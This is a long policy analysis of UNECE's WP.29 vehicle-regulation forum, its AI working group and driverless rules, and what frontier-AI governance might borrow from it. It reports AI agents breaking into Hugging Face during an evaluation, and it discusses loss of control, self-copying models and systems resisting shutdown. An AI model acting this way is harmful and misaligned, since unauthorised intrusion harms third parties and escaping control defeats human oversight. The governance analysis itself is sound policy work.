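The firmest recommendation is that an update to AI software should not significantly change a certified function unless the manufacturer goes through certification again. OICA and the motorists' federation FIA had already discussed this in September 2022. OICA questioned the FIA's preference for AI built for a single task and trained on labelled examples. But according to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), OICA agreed that a new version of approved software needs approval when it is based on AI. Without this requirement,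 each car might adjust its own emergency braking after every journey, and within weeks the cars would differ from one another and no longer match their certificate.

### Who called a framework premature?

*Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), a paper from the British Department for Transport (DfT), started a debate in November 2024 on whether the forum needed a new group. The British delegate listed six UN Regulations, on braking, steering, emergency braking and driver assistance, that require an assessment of functional safety, meaning whether a system remains safe when part of it malfunctions. Approval authorities had no common framework for assessing AI in such systems. He wanted the new group to help authorities decide whether a manufacturer had followed appropriate processes.

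Germany, France, the Netherlands, Sweden, Liechtenstein, China and the European Commission supported the proposal. The Dutch delegate saw useful precedents in the audits under Regulations 155 and 156. China's delegate thought the time was right and offered to help lead the group, but warned that AI rules would be harder to draft because AI in cars overlaps with traditional vehicle technology. Canada wanted any group to address only the authorities' specific problem.

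The United States would not support a new group without a list of objectives, needs and activities. Its delegate advised the forum to go slowly and said a full UN regulatory framework would be premature because the technology was still in development. She did support an inventory of existing standards. Britain had not asked for a full framework, but Liechtenstein had mentioned one and China had spoken of drafting regulations, so the United States was objecting mainly to what the group might lead to.

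OICA, by contrast, said that a new group should translate countries' existing "horizontal" laws, meaning general AI laws that apply across industries, into common provisions for cars without adding requirements. Under this plan, for example, the group would turn a general duty to control the quality of training data into one agreed statement of what a manufacturer must show about the data used to train its emergency braking system. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar route within Europe. Most of its duties for high-risk AI don't apply to vehicles directly, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes vehicle rules.

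In slides explaining the industry's reasoning, Abate argues that manufacturers must test software against the relevant regulations before a car goes on sale, whether or not the software was produced by machine learning. Type approval therefore already covers some of the risks of AI in steering, brakes and driver assistance, but it does not cover speech recognition or heated seats.

The industry has a point about duplication, since a carmaker gains nothing from proving the same thing under two laws. But existing regulations didn't answer the British question of how an inspector should examine a trained network. The United States had no general AI law comparable to those of the EU and China, so a common text based on such laws would have drawn mostly on theirs, which may have been one more reason for American caution.

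### The working group on AI

Britain and Germany returned in March 2025 with a narrower proposal for an informal working group on AI, UNECE's *AI* (2025). The group would review existing standards, research and laws, write guidance on best practice, report back, and then consider whether more work was needed. This time the United States supported the proposal. The EU's representative said the group's results shouldn't prejudge whether governments needed to draft requirements later. WP.29 could therefore set up the group without settling the dispute about regulation.

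The AI informal group's co-chairs come from Britain, Japan and the United States, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). China and Germany had also offered to help lead it. China, a co-chair of the group that drafted the driverless rules, has taken part in the AI group as a contributor and presented six papers for the literature review in March 2026.

The group's plan to finish in a year was too ambitious. In March 2026 WP.29 adopted the revised terms of reference in UNECE's *AI informal group* (2026). These changed the best-practice guidance into a "reference document" with guiding questions and answers, limited to safety systems that regulations already cover. The Commission asked whether the change still served the governments that needed help, and whether the group just needed more time. Sweden accepted the new terms but said the forum would eventually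 have to clarify how approval authorities should assess AI, which Britain had asked for in 2024.

By then the group had compiled a list of uses, a literature review and a catalogue of risks. The April 2026 version contained 23 risks, arranged by stage from specification to use on the road. One is distribution shift, when a system meets conditions unlike its training data, such as snow after training only on dry roads. OICA and CLEPA proposed a list of 14 risks. Britain wanted to add six organisational risks, including a lack of independence between the people who develop a system and those who check it. The May draft has a category for risks to the whole system, including weak governance, which seems to reflect the British concern.

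Most of this concerns manufacturers' practices and requires nothing of them. Of the group's papers, the April draft comes closest to recommending new rules. It notes that existing regulations might need evaluation because AI raises its own problems of testing and updating.

Two years after Britain's request, authorities still have no agreed method for assessing AI in a braking system. In June 2026 WP.29 extended the mandate for a year. At the July meeting the co-chairs backed a reorganisation of the draft to fix "structural shortcomings", and in September the group had a new outline and a form for proposing changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It scheduled further meetings in Tokyo, online and in Washington. The group aims to have a formal document for WP.29's June 2027 session. Delegates must submit working documents twelve weeks ahead, so the text has to be ready by about the end of March.

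### A separate proposal for products with AI

Another UNECE body, the Working Party on Regulatory Cooperation and Standardization Policies (WP.6), was quicker than WP.29 to produce a general text on AI. WP.6 deals with technical rules and standards for many kinds of products. It works through recommendations and, unlike WP.29, has no treaty like the 1958 Agreement.

In autumn 2024 WP.6 issued a declaration on products with embedded AI, such as consumer electronics, medical devices and industrial machinery. The declaration builds on a "common regulatory arrangement", a framework for voluntary cooperation between governments, according to eTrade for all's *UNECE launches declaration on products with embedded AI calling for global cooperation*. The University of Stirling says Markus Krebsz, an honorary professor of risk management, developed its principles.

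Governments that followed the arrangement would use common international standards, assess products' risks, check that products meet the rules and monitor them after sale. High-risk products would also need human oversight. AGORA's *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (30 October 2024), a database entry, lists these elements in a machine-written summary that its editors had not yet reviewed. *UNECE issues declaration on AI embedded products*, an online summary and also a weak source, adds that low-risk products would need little supervision. A smart speaker might therefore face few checks, while a surgical device would need a person able to intervene.

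WP.6 issued the declaration as a body, and it is unclear which governments, if any, have committed to applying it. There is also no clear evidence that any country has since written the arrangement into its law. AGORA records it as enacted by the United Nations, but the United Nations can't turn a voluntary arrangement into national law. The same online summary reports that the arrangement excludes weapons and autonomous vehicles. UNECE already has a treaty that can make common vehicle rules binding.

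### Rules for driving, whatever the software

The driverless rules of June 2026 contain little that is specific to AI. None of the headings in NHTSA's summary of the January draft is about AI. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) calls the result "strictly technology-neutral", and Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick describes it similarly. Both CLEPA and the university took part in the work and have reason to praise it, but the headings support their description. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has to meet the same standard as software that engineers wrote line by line.

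The draft GTR does include a statement on the use of AI. On 19 December 2025, CLEPA and OICA proposed clarifying it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and their paper went through two revisions. The statement probably explains how the rules relate to AI without adding separate requirements, since NHTSA's summary mentions none. Proposed guidance covers AI in more detail. UNECE's *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025), an agenda item for GRVA's September 2025 meeting, lists a proposal on how to assess the datasets used for automated driving systems.

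In January 2026 the Canadian delegate, whose government had co-chaired the driverless drafting, urged the AI experts not to consider regulation mature enough, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). The United States had likewise called an AI framework premature in 2024, but in 2026 it voted for driving rules that cover systems built on AI. Those two American positions are consistent if a government is willing to set standards for how a vehicle behaves on the road but not for how its makers build it.

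The forum also had more time and a clearer task for the driving rules. It had worked on automated vehicles since 2014 and had a date for the vote, whereas the AI group first met in 2025 and still has no instruction to write a rule. The larger difference is probably the subject. Everyone involved in the driving rules wanted cars to avoid crashes and could pursue that without agreeing on what AI is. AI in vehicles also affects braking, emissions and driver monitoring, each with its own dangers and existing regulations.

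Technology-neutral rules enabled governments to reach a vote, but an assessor reviewing a safety case for a neural network still has to decide whether its training data were good enough and whether its tests would reveal a rare failure. Authorities may start granting approvals under Regulation No. 185 about five months before WP.29 is due to consider the AI group's reference document. Until then, they will have to decide for themselves how to examine the AI, with help from industry standards such as ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles.

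## Which of the conditions behind the forum's record hold for frontier AI?

WP.29 wrote binding rules for driverless cars, but using the same procedures it has so far produced only non-binding advice on AI. Its record must therefore depend partly on the conditions it worked under. Six conditions seem to have made vehicle rules easier to agree on and enforce. They mostly occurred together, so nobody can say how much each one mattered, but projects that lacked one of them give some clues.

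### Six conditions that helped

Carmakers and their governments profit from trade. The European Commission lists removing technical barriers to trade as one purpose of the two vehicle agreements, alongside safety and the environment. A project with no commercial interest behind it tends to make little progress. For example, when WP.29 discussed automated versions of small four-wheeled vehicles, the motorcycle makers' association, whose members made none, declined to lead the work.

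Vehicles are also discrete products that engineers can test. Even the driverless rules, which set few fixed limits, require manufacturers to test their claims. But authorities still have no agreed method for assessing AI inside vehicles.

Many governments already had vehicle regulators with legal powers when they joined the treaties. The US Congress authorised binding vehicle safety standards in 1966, three decades before the 1998 Agreement. NHTSA can therefore put a GTR through the procedure it uses for its own rules.

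NHTSA has kept a census of fatal crashes on American roads since 1975, and one of its standing orders requires timely reports of certain crashes involving automated or assisted driving, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026).

A single vehicle failure does limited damage because most crashes harm only the people at the scene. Even a design fault that affects many vehicles usually causes harm slowly enough for officials to react. For example, the Japanese supplier Takata sold airbag inflators that could explode and throw metal fragments at the driver. Carmakers recalled about 67 million of them in the United States, where they had killed fewer than 30 people over more than a decade.

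Officials can also check compliance after sale by buying lamps or testing cars already in use. Outsiders can check too, as the Volkswagen case showed.

### Vehicles and frontier AI compared

The vehicle negotiators could take two more conditions for granted, so both are easy to overlook. The first is that military vehicles are separate from civil ones. American safety standards exempt vehicles built for and sold directly to the armed forces, so NHTSA can discuss braking with China without discussing army lorries. The second is that several regions build cars. By OICA's count, China and the United States made a little under half of the world's motor vehicles in 2024, so Europe and Japan negotiated as large producers too.

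| Condition | Vehicles | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers and states gain from trade | One design can serve many markets | Developers already sell abroad, mostly without approval; Washington limits chip sales to China | Partly |
| The product is discrete and testable | Test bench, track and simulator | Testers can examine one version, but not every use of it | Partly |
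| Regulators have legal power | Long-standing agencies | Yes in the EU and China; only bills at the US federal level | Not in the United States |
| Accident data show what goes wrong | Decades of crash records | Thousands of mostly limited incidents, no catastrophes to study | For everyday harms |
| One failure does limited damage | Local harm, and recalls work | Some experts expect far larger harm; nobody can recall published weights | Disputed |
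| Officials can check products in use | They can buy a car and test it | They can test released models, but not those a company keeps for itself | For released models |
| Military products are separate | Separate vehicles, exempt from the rules | The same model can serve both | No |
| Several regions make the product | Europe, Japan, South Korea and others | Mainly the United States and China | No |

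### Who gains from common AI rules?

A carmaker needs approval or certification in each market, so a common rule saves it money immediately. A frontier developer can serve customers in a hundred countries from data centres at home, and few of those countries ask to inspect the model first. So it gains less from a common rule, at least until national rules multiply.

Wasi and colleagues argue that an AI system can count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, and that such differences act as a trade barrier, especially for small firms. American companies already face a similar problem at home. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Presumably most of them had nothing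 to do with frontier models. The group's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December that the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach or not", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Carmakers could make the same argument for harmonizing vehicle rules through WP.29.

The governments' interests in AI have less in common with those of the vehicle negotiators. Washington shuts Chinese driving software out of its market, but it has not tried to stop China from building cars. With AI, it is trying to limit what Chinese developers can build. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop them renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Members of Congress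 want to go further and permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. A government trying to limit a rival's AI will judge a common rule partly by whether it helps that rival, a concern that does not seem to have come up in Geneva over headlamp rules.

### Testing a model, and finding it

Evaluators can test one version of a model as engineers test one type of car, but the test covers less of its possible behavior. Wasi and colleagues compare an AI standard with ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, which made Europe's data-protection law easier to apply. ISO 27001 governs how a company works, but an AI standard would also have to govern what a model does, and the same model can respond differently to a prompt that nobody tried during certification. A car also meets situations that its makers didn't test, but its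 controls limit it to steering, accelerating and braking.

Engineers have also had longer to agree on how to argue that a car is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on AI safety cases, points out that carmakers have ISO 26262, a standard for managing the risk of electronic faults, and that frontier AI lacks comparable standards. This gap could close, since ISO 26262 dates only from 2011, half a century after the first headlamp regulation.

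Access is a harder problem than method, because AI developers use their best models internally before releasing them, whereas vehicle rules apply only when a maker wants to sell. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack did not depend on a sale, so a certificate issued at the point of sale would have come too late.

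In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), responded to this sort of risk in September by calling on developers to improve their models more slowly. His first step, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is for each company to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they can check training as well as finished models. OpenAI made the same commitment. The closest practice in vehicle regulation is the factory inspection. An approval authority can withdraw a certificate if a factory refuses entry, but evaluators who attend at a company's invitation have no such sanction.

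Published weights pose the opposite difficulty, since governments can easily test them but can't get them back. Rules on publication would also affect China more than the United States. Chinese President Xi Jinping has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China would probably see strict limits on publishing weights as limits on its foreign policy.

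### American law

In late 2026 no general federal law lets an American official refuse a frontier model or order its withdrawal. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's November survey, describes several bills that would change this. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike any vehicle approval, this power would extend to models that a company has never sold. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

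The bill's prospects are uncertain. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, but her Republican co-author hasn't accepted the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The administration has also resisted action by the states. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader about a Republican's bill on frontier developers, and the bill then failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

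A licensing law would probably end up in court, because developers could argue that the constitution protects a language model's output as speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval before release could survive such a challenge, since the procedure gives developers ways to contest a decision. The paper uses aviation as one precedent, where the Federal Aviation Administration first approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, the factory that makes copies.

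The vehicle treaties' division of labour depends on national agencies taking a common text through domestic rulemaking. Without a federal law, the United States has no AI agency that could do this. Even an agency with the legal power might not adopt the text, as NHTSA's handling of the driverless GTR shows. Government purchasing offers a way around the missing law. Wasi and colleagues cite the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which became a security requirement through a 2021 executive order and the procurement rules that followed. Federal agencies could likewise buy only models that came with test results in a common form. That would influence only companies that want government contracts.

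### How bad could one failure be?

AI incidents so far have been numerous, and most have done limited harm. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference paper by a Chinese-led group of experts, reports that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that collects news reports, so some of the increase must reflect greater press attention. Road-safety officials can divide deaths by kilometres driven, but nobody publishes a comparable measure of AI use, so the incident counts can't be converted into a rate.

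Warnings of much larger harm rest on judgement. The Indian Express reports Amodei's estimate that within six to twelve months powerful agents with harmful aims could set up lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). No accident record supports either estimate or could refute it in advance.

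A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall published weights or copies that the model has made of itself elsewhere. European approval before sale suits products that can't be recalled better than American self-certification, which depends heavily on recalls. But most leading AI developers are in the United States, where vehicle makers self-certify.

### Armies, and a market of two

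An army can use the same general-purpose model as a bank, perhaps with fewer restrictions. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), added that such systems shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese account that Rediff cites refers more generally to keeping AI under human control.

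That promise limits what soldiers do with a model. It doesn't require either side to reveal what its models can do, whereas a useful common test would.

Frontier AI's small number of producers could make a rule easier to agree on but also easier to undermine. The Korea Times article, an opinion piece, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. The American and Chinese governments could therefore agree on a rule covering nine-tenths of that capacity without persuading 60 others. But if either refused, countries such as Germany and Japan, which have kept the vehicle treaties useful without full American participation, would have few frontier developers of their own to regulate.

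This concentration may not last for any particular capability. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. Many more companies and countries could then build it, including some that had no part in writing the rules.

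### The case for transfer

AI services cross borders, and national tests are starting to diverge. The UNECE product declaration of 2024, as AGORA records it, warns that countries might interpret or test requirements on embedded AI differently. The same problem brought Europe's lighting experts together in the 1950s.

Developers are also asking for rules. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares current AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if poorly designed or operated. It proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a release. Amodei based the proposal on the FAA, but a Geneva-style text could specify the tests.

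Carmakers asked WP.29 for rules because they wanted predictable access to markets, and AI developers don't need purer motives than that. David Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and shouldn't help decide how the industry polices itself. This is a good reason for governments to write the rules, but a weaker reason to have none, since WP.29 has imposed costs on firms that asked for its rules.

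The United States and China, though rivals, have also started on the least contentious part. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. The 1998 Agreement similarly provides shared test methods but leaves decisions to each country. On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But his administration had voted for a UN text on driverless cars in June, so it evidently tolerates some international rules, particularly those it can decline to adopt.

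Law has also adapted to a frightening machine before. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* cites Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required at least three people to accompany a road vehicle, one of them walking ahead with a red flag, and limited its speed to 4 miles an hour. Liability, insurance and safety rules later made such precautions unnecessary, but this took a century and a great many people were killed in the meantime, which makes the example less reassuring.

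### The case against: whether to build

WP.29 sets conditions for vehicles that companies want to sell, and a company that dislikes the conditions can still keep a prototype it doesn't sell. The forum has never had to decide whether driverless cars should exist, but AI rulemakers may have to decide whether anyone should build certain systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to keep operating when a person tries to switch the system off.

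Amodei favours the comparison with cars, but his June essay says that the most powerful systems may, perhaps soon, look more like nuclear materials that could go into weapons, and that governments might then need harsher measures. The research literature makes a similar division. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) treats domestic safety regulation as a category of its own, and finds that researchers writing about it are fairly optimistic that governments can build on methods from nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead governs who may have the technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* connects the two by proposing that only developers who accept oversight should get the latest chips, whereas WP.29 does not control access to any of the parts or materials needed to make a car.

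One reply is that whether to build and how to build aren't separate questions. In November 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, examine and hold back their models, so asking only whether to build AI treats disaster as a matter of chance. An approval system can also answer both questions. Under the scheme in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a developer would have to make a safety case for releasing a model before starting to develop it, so a refusal would mean not building it.

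The 1998 Agreement allows national authorities to reach different decisions from the same text because the effects are mostly local. If the Dutch wrongly approve a driving system that Germany keeps out, the accidents happen in the Netherlands. The effects of frontier AI could be international. Suppose an American authority refused a training run that it thought too dangerous, and a Chinese authority allowed a similar one. If the resulting model could attack computers anywhere, the United States would be exposed too, and it would have lost whatever advantage the model would have brought. A treaty on such models would need to bind both governments to the same decision, which the American and Chinese delegations in Geneva have never accepted, even for brakes.

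### Which AI problems resemble vehicle safety?

A practical way to sort the problems is to ask whether a country that enforces a rule at home benefits even if others don't.

The conditions clearly hold for reliability. If a model gives wrong medical advice or fails in a factory's control software, better testing protects customers in the country that demands it, and common methods save developers from repeating the work. The conditions also hold for incident reporting. Aviation and road-safety officials learn from accidents abroad, and a shared form for reporting AI incidents would gradually provide some of the data that regulators lack. The same is true of audits of how a company secures its systems and documents its tests. Ho and colleagues place harmonising regulation under two functions, setting standards and helping countries implement them, and WP.29 does both.

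Misuse is an intermediate case. Governments can agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and a government that blocks an unsafe service reduces the danger at home. That protection is incomplete, because criminals can attack from a country with laxer rules or use model weights that a developer has published elsewhere.

Vehicle-style rules are a poor fit for loss of control. They could still require developers to test containment, limit what agents can reach and report escapes, and these duties would have been relevant to the Hugging Face attack. But the rules would have to apply before sale, inspectors would need access to models in training, and a country with strict rules would still be exposed to mistakes made elsewhere.

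The WP.29 precedent doesn't fit racing between states at all. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered the proposed slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins", and quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Each government fears that the other would keep going, and a common test method wouldn't change that. For risks of this kind, Ho and colleagues look to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. They expect adequate monitoring across major political divides to be very hard, though they think the great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. WP.29 has no inspectors of its own and has never asked a government to give up a car that a rival might build.

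## What could today's AI bodies borrow from it?

Common test methods and incident reports are the parts of AI governance that best suit WP.29's way of working. Several bodies already work on one or the other, but none can adopt a technical rule that binds both American and Chinese developers.

### What the present bodies can decide

| Body | Are the US and China both involved? | What it produces |
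|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Yes, as UN members | Scientific assessments and discussion |
| Network of AI safety institutes | US only | Joint tests and shared methods |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Yes, through national standards bodies | Voluntary standards |
| Council of Europe convention | US signed in 2024; China took no part | Binding duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
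| G7 reporting process | US only | Companies' own accounts of how they manage risk |
| White House accord | American companies only | Voluntary controls and audits |
| US–China dialogue | Yes | Exchanges of practice and a planned alert channel |

The UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members in February 2026 to assess research without prescribing policy. The United States voted against the appointments. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel released its first findings on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue, a UN meeting on AI governance, was due to open in Geneva. The panel warned of a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they regulate AI but could miss the chance to act if they wait for conclusive proof. Its later report on AI agents advises governments not to wait until researchers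 can explain how accidents happen, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and declines if it loses the balance between them. At WP.29, the government experts who weigh the evidence also draft the rules. The UN panel is more independent than WP.29 but further from making decisions.

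At a summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to set up a framework for managing AI risks by 2027, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He also proposed comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). These proposals are close to what a vehicle working party does.

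The AI safety institutes have the people for this work. Ten governments and regional bodies, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched the institutes' international network in November 2024, and a year later they replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement" and "evaluation". Its members test advanced models together, but they can't require anyone to use their methods.

The ISO/IEC committee, SC 42, is a joint body of the two main international standards organisations. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI, and outside auditors certify companies against it. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. The G7 process is less demanding. Companies fill in a questionnaire about their risk management, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers without checking them.

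On 3 December, the signatories of the September 2026 White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By then they should also announce how they will check that models don't reach computer systems in unexpected ways. But the minimum standards for internal controls, which the companies write themselves, aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a standard to audit against.

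The US–China dialogue involves the two governments that matter most but has the least in writing. In September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first exchange on AI within their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later the presidents agreed on a separate dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert. On 20 November, President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

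The US and Chinese presidents' understanding that humans must take part in military decisions appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Vehicle rules are published, so governments that disagree about them can at least refer to the same text.

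### Aviation and shipping: checking the regulators

Analysts who want an international AI body usually look to organisations with more power over states than WP.29 has. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) proposed a global framework built around a regulatory agency, either a new one or an existing body given the task. They use a definition of "hard" law that combines precise rules, a binding obligation, and a third party with authority to interpret and apply them. Most UN Regulations are precise and binding, but no third party has authority over the national authorities that apply them.

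The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) partly fills that gap for aircraft. Its 193 member states accept one another's certificates, as countries do under the 1958 Agreement, provided the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited its member states. The auditors check a state's aviation law, its inspectors and whether it follows up on safety problems, and ICAO publishes a score.

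In 2015 ICAO publicly flagged a serious safety concern about Thailand's supervision of its airlines. ICAO can't ground an airline, but Japan and South Korea restricted new Thai flights, and the United States downgraded the country's rating. Thailand reorganised its regulator and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. WP.29 has no way to tell its parties that a national authority, such as the Dutch or German one, needs more engineers.

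The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has required audits of its member states since 2016. Port officials can also board a foreign ship and detain it as unsafe even if it has a valid certificate.

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues (2023) apply this model to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Under their proposal, an international organisation would certify national regimes and leave companies to the national regulators. Certified countries would refuse imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and might also withhold chips from those countries. The organisation would not need to hold any company's model weights, which makes the scheme easier to accept than direct inspection. But an honest audit today would find that the United States has no general federal AI regulator, and few countries are in a position to shut out American AI the way they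 shut out Thai charter flights.

### Finance and nuclear energy: pressure and inspection

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty, and its standards aren't legally binding. Its members review one another and publish a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, including countries that never joined. Banks treat customers in listed countries with more suspicion. A 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund estimated that listing cuts the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and changed its laws to get off it.

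FATF can also discipline a member. It suspended Russia in February 2023, whereas Russia still votes on vehicle rules in Geneva. But while Washington could use a similar AI list against a small country with lax rules, no list would do much to the United States. FATF's power comes from the large financial centres its members control, and the equivalent for AI is chips and cloud computing, much of which American companies control.

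Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check governments' own declarations. Each state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and the inspectors weigh and measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. If the figures don't match, the agency's board can take the case to the UN Security Council. These checks missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, so in 1997 the agency adopted an additional protocol. States that accept it let inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice.

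Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way. Model weights would be harder to count because anyone with access can copy them over a network, whereas plutonium, for which the IAEA's threshold for concern is 8 kg, has to be physically moved. The United States and China also have less experience of being inspected than the analogy suggests, because as recognised nuclear-weapon states they open to the IAEA only the civilian sites they choose to offer.

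Audits of regulators would be the easiest of these additions for a WP.29-style body to adopt, because they require neither sanctions nor access to a company's models.

### One design, worked through

A common rule on reporting AI incidents would be a sensible place to start, because the United States and China have already agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, and governments can report accidents in the same form without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

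Today's AI bodies would begin by setting up a working party with a one-year deadline. Like the driverless group, it might have six co-chairs, who could come from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and a country that mainly imports AI, such as Kenya. The safety institutes would write the first draft. China is outside their network, so its government would have to send its own experts from the start.

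The text would define a reportable incident, such as an AI system entering or changing a computer that its operator had no permission to use. A developer would send a short notice within 72 hours of having reason to think its system was involved, and a full report within 30 days. The owner of the affected computer would use the same form. A machine-readable form would let authorities compare reports automatically. Wasi and colleagues propose the same idea for labels describing an AI system's bias, energy use and training data.

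Governments would then adopt the text in a binding and a voluntary version, as they did with the driverless rules. Parties to the binding version would have to make developers report, and would accept a report filed with any one of them, so a company selling in Paris, Tokyo and London would file once. The voluntary version would contain the same definitions and form, but a government that voted for it would only have to publish, within a year, how it had used the text. The EU should have one vote in this body, since a single office in Brussels already supervises general-purpose models for the whole Union.

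AI bodies would need to amend their rules faster than WP.29 does. At WP.29, nearly ten months pass between the deadline for documents and an amendment's entry into force. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows more than fivefold in that time. With a six-week document deadline and a 60-day objection period, the wait would be a little over three months, and task length would grow to about 1.8 times its starting value.

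With two votes a year, a proposal that just missed a deadline would still take more than nine months. The working party would therefore need an emergency procedure, such as a four-fifths online vote for a change that lapses after six months unless the next session confirms it. Only the parts of the text that will change, such as the categories of attack, would need this procedure. The date of the incident and the owner of the computer will always belong on the form.

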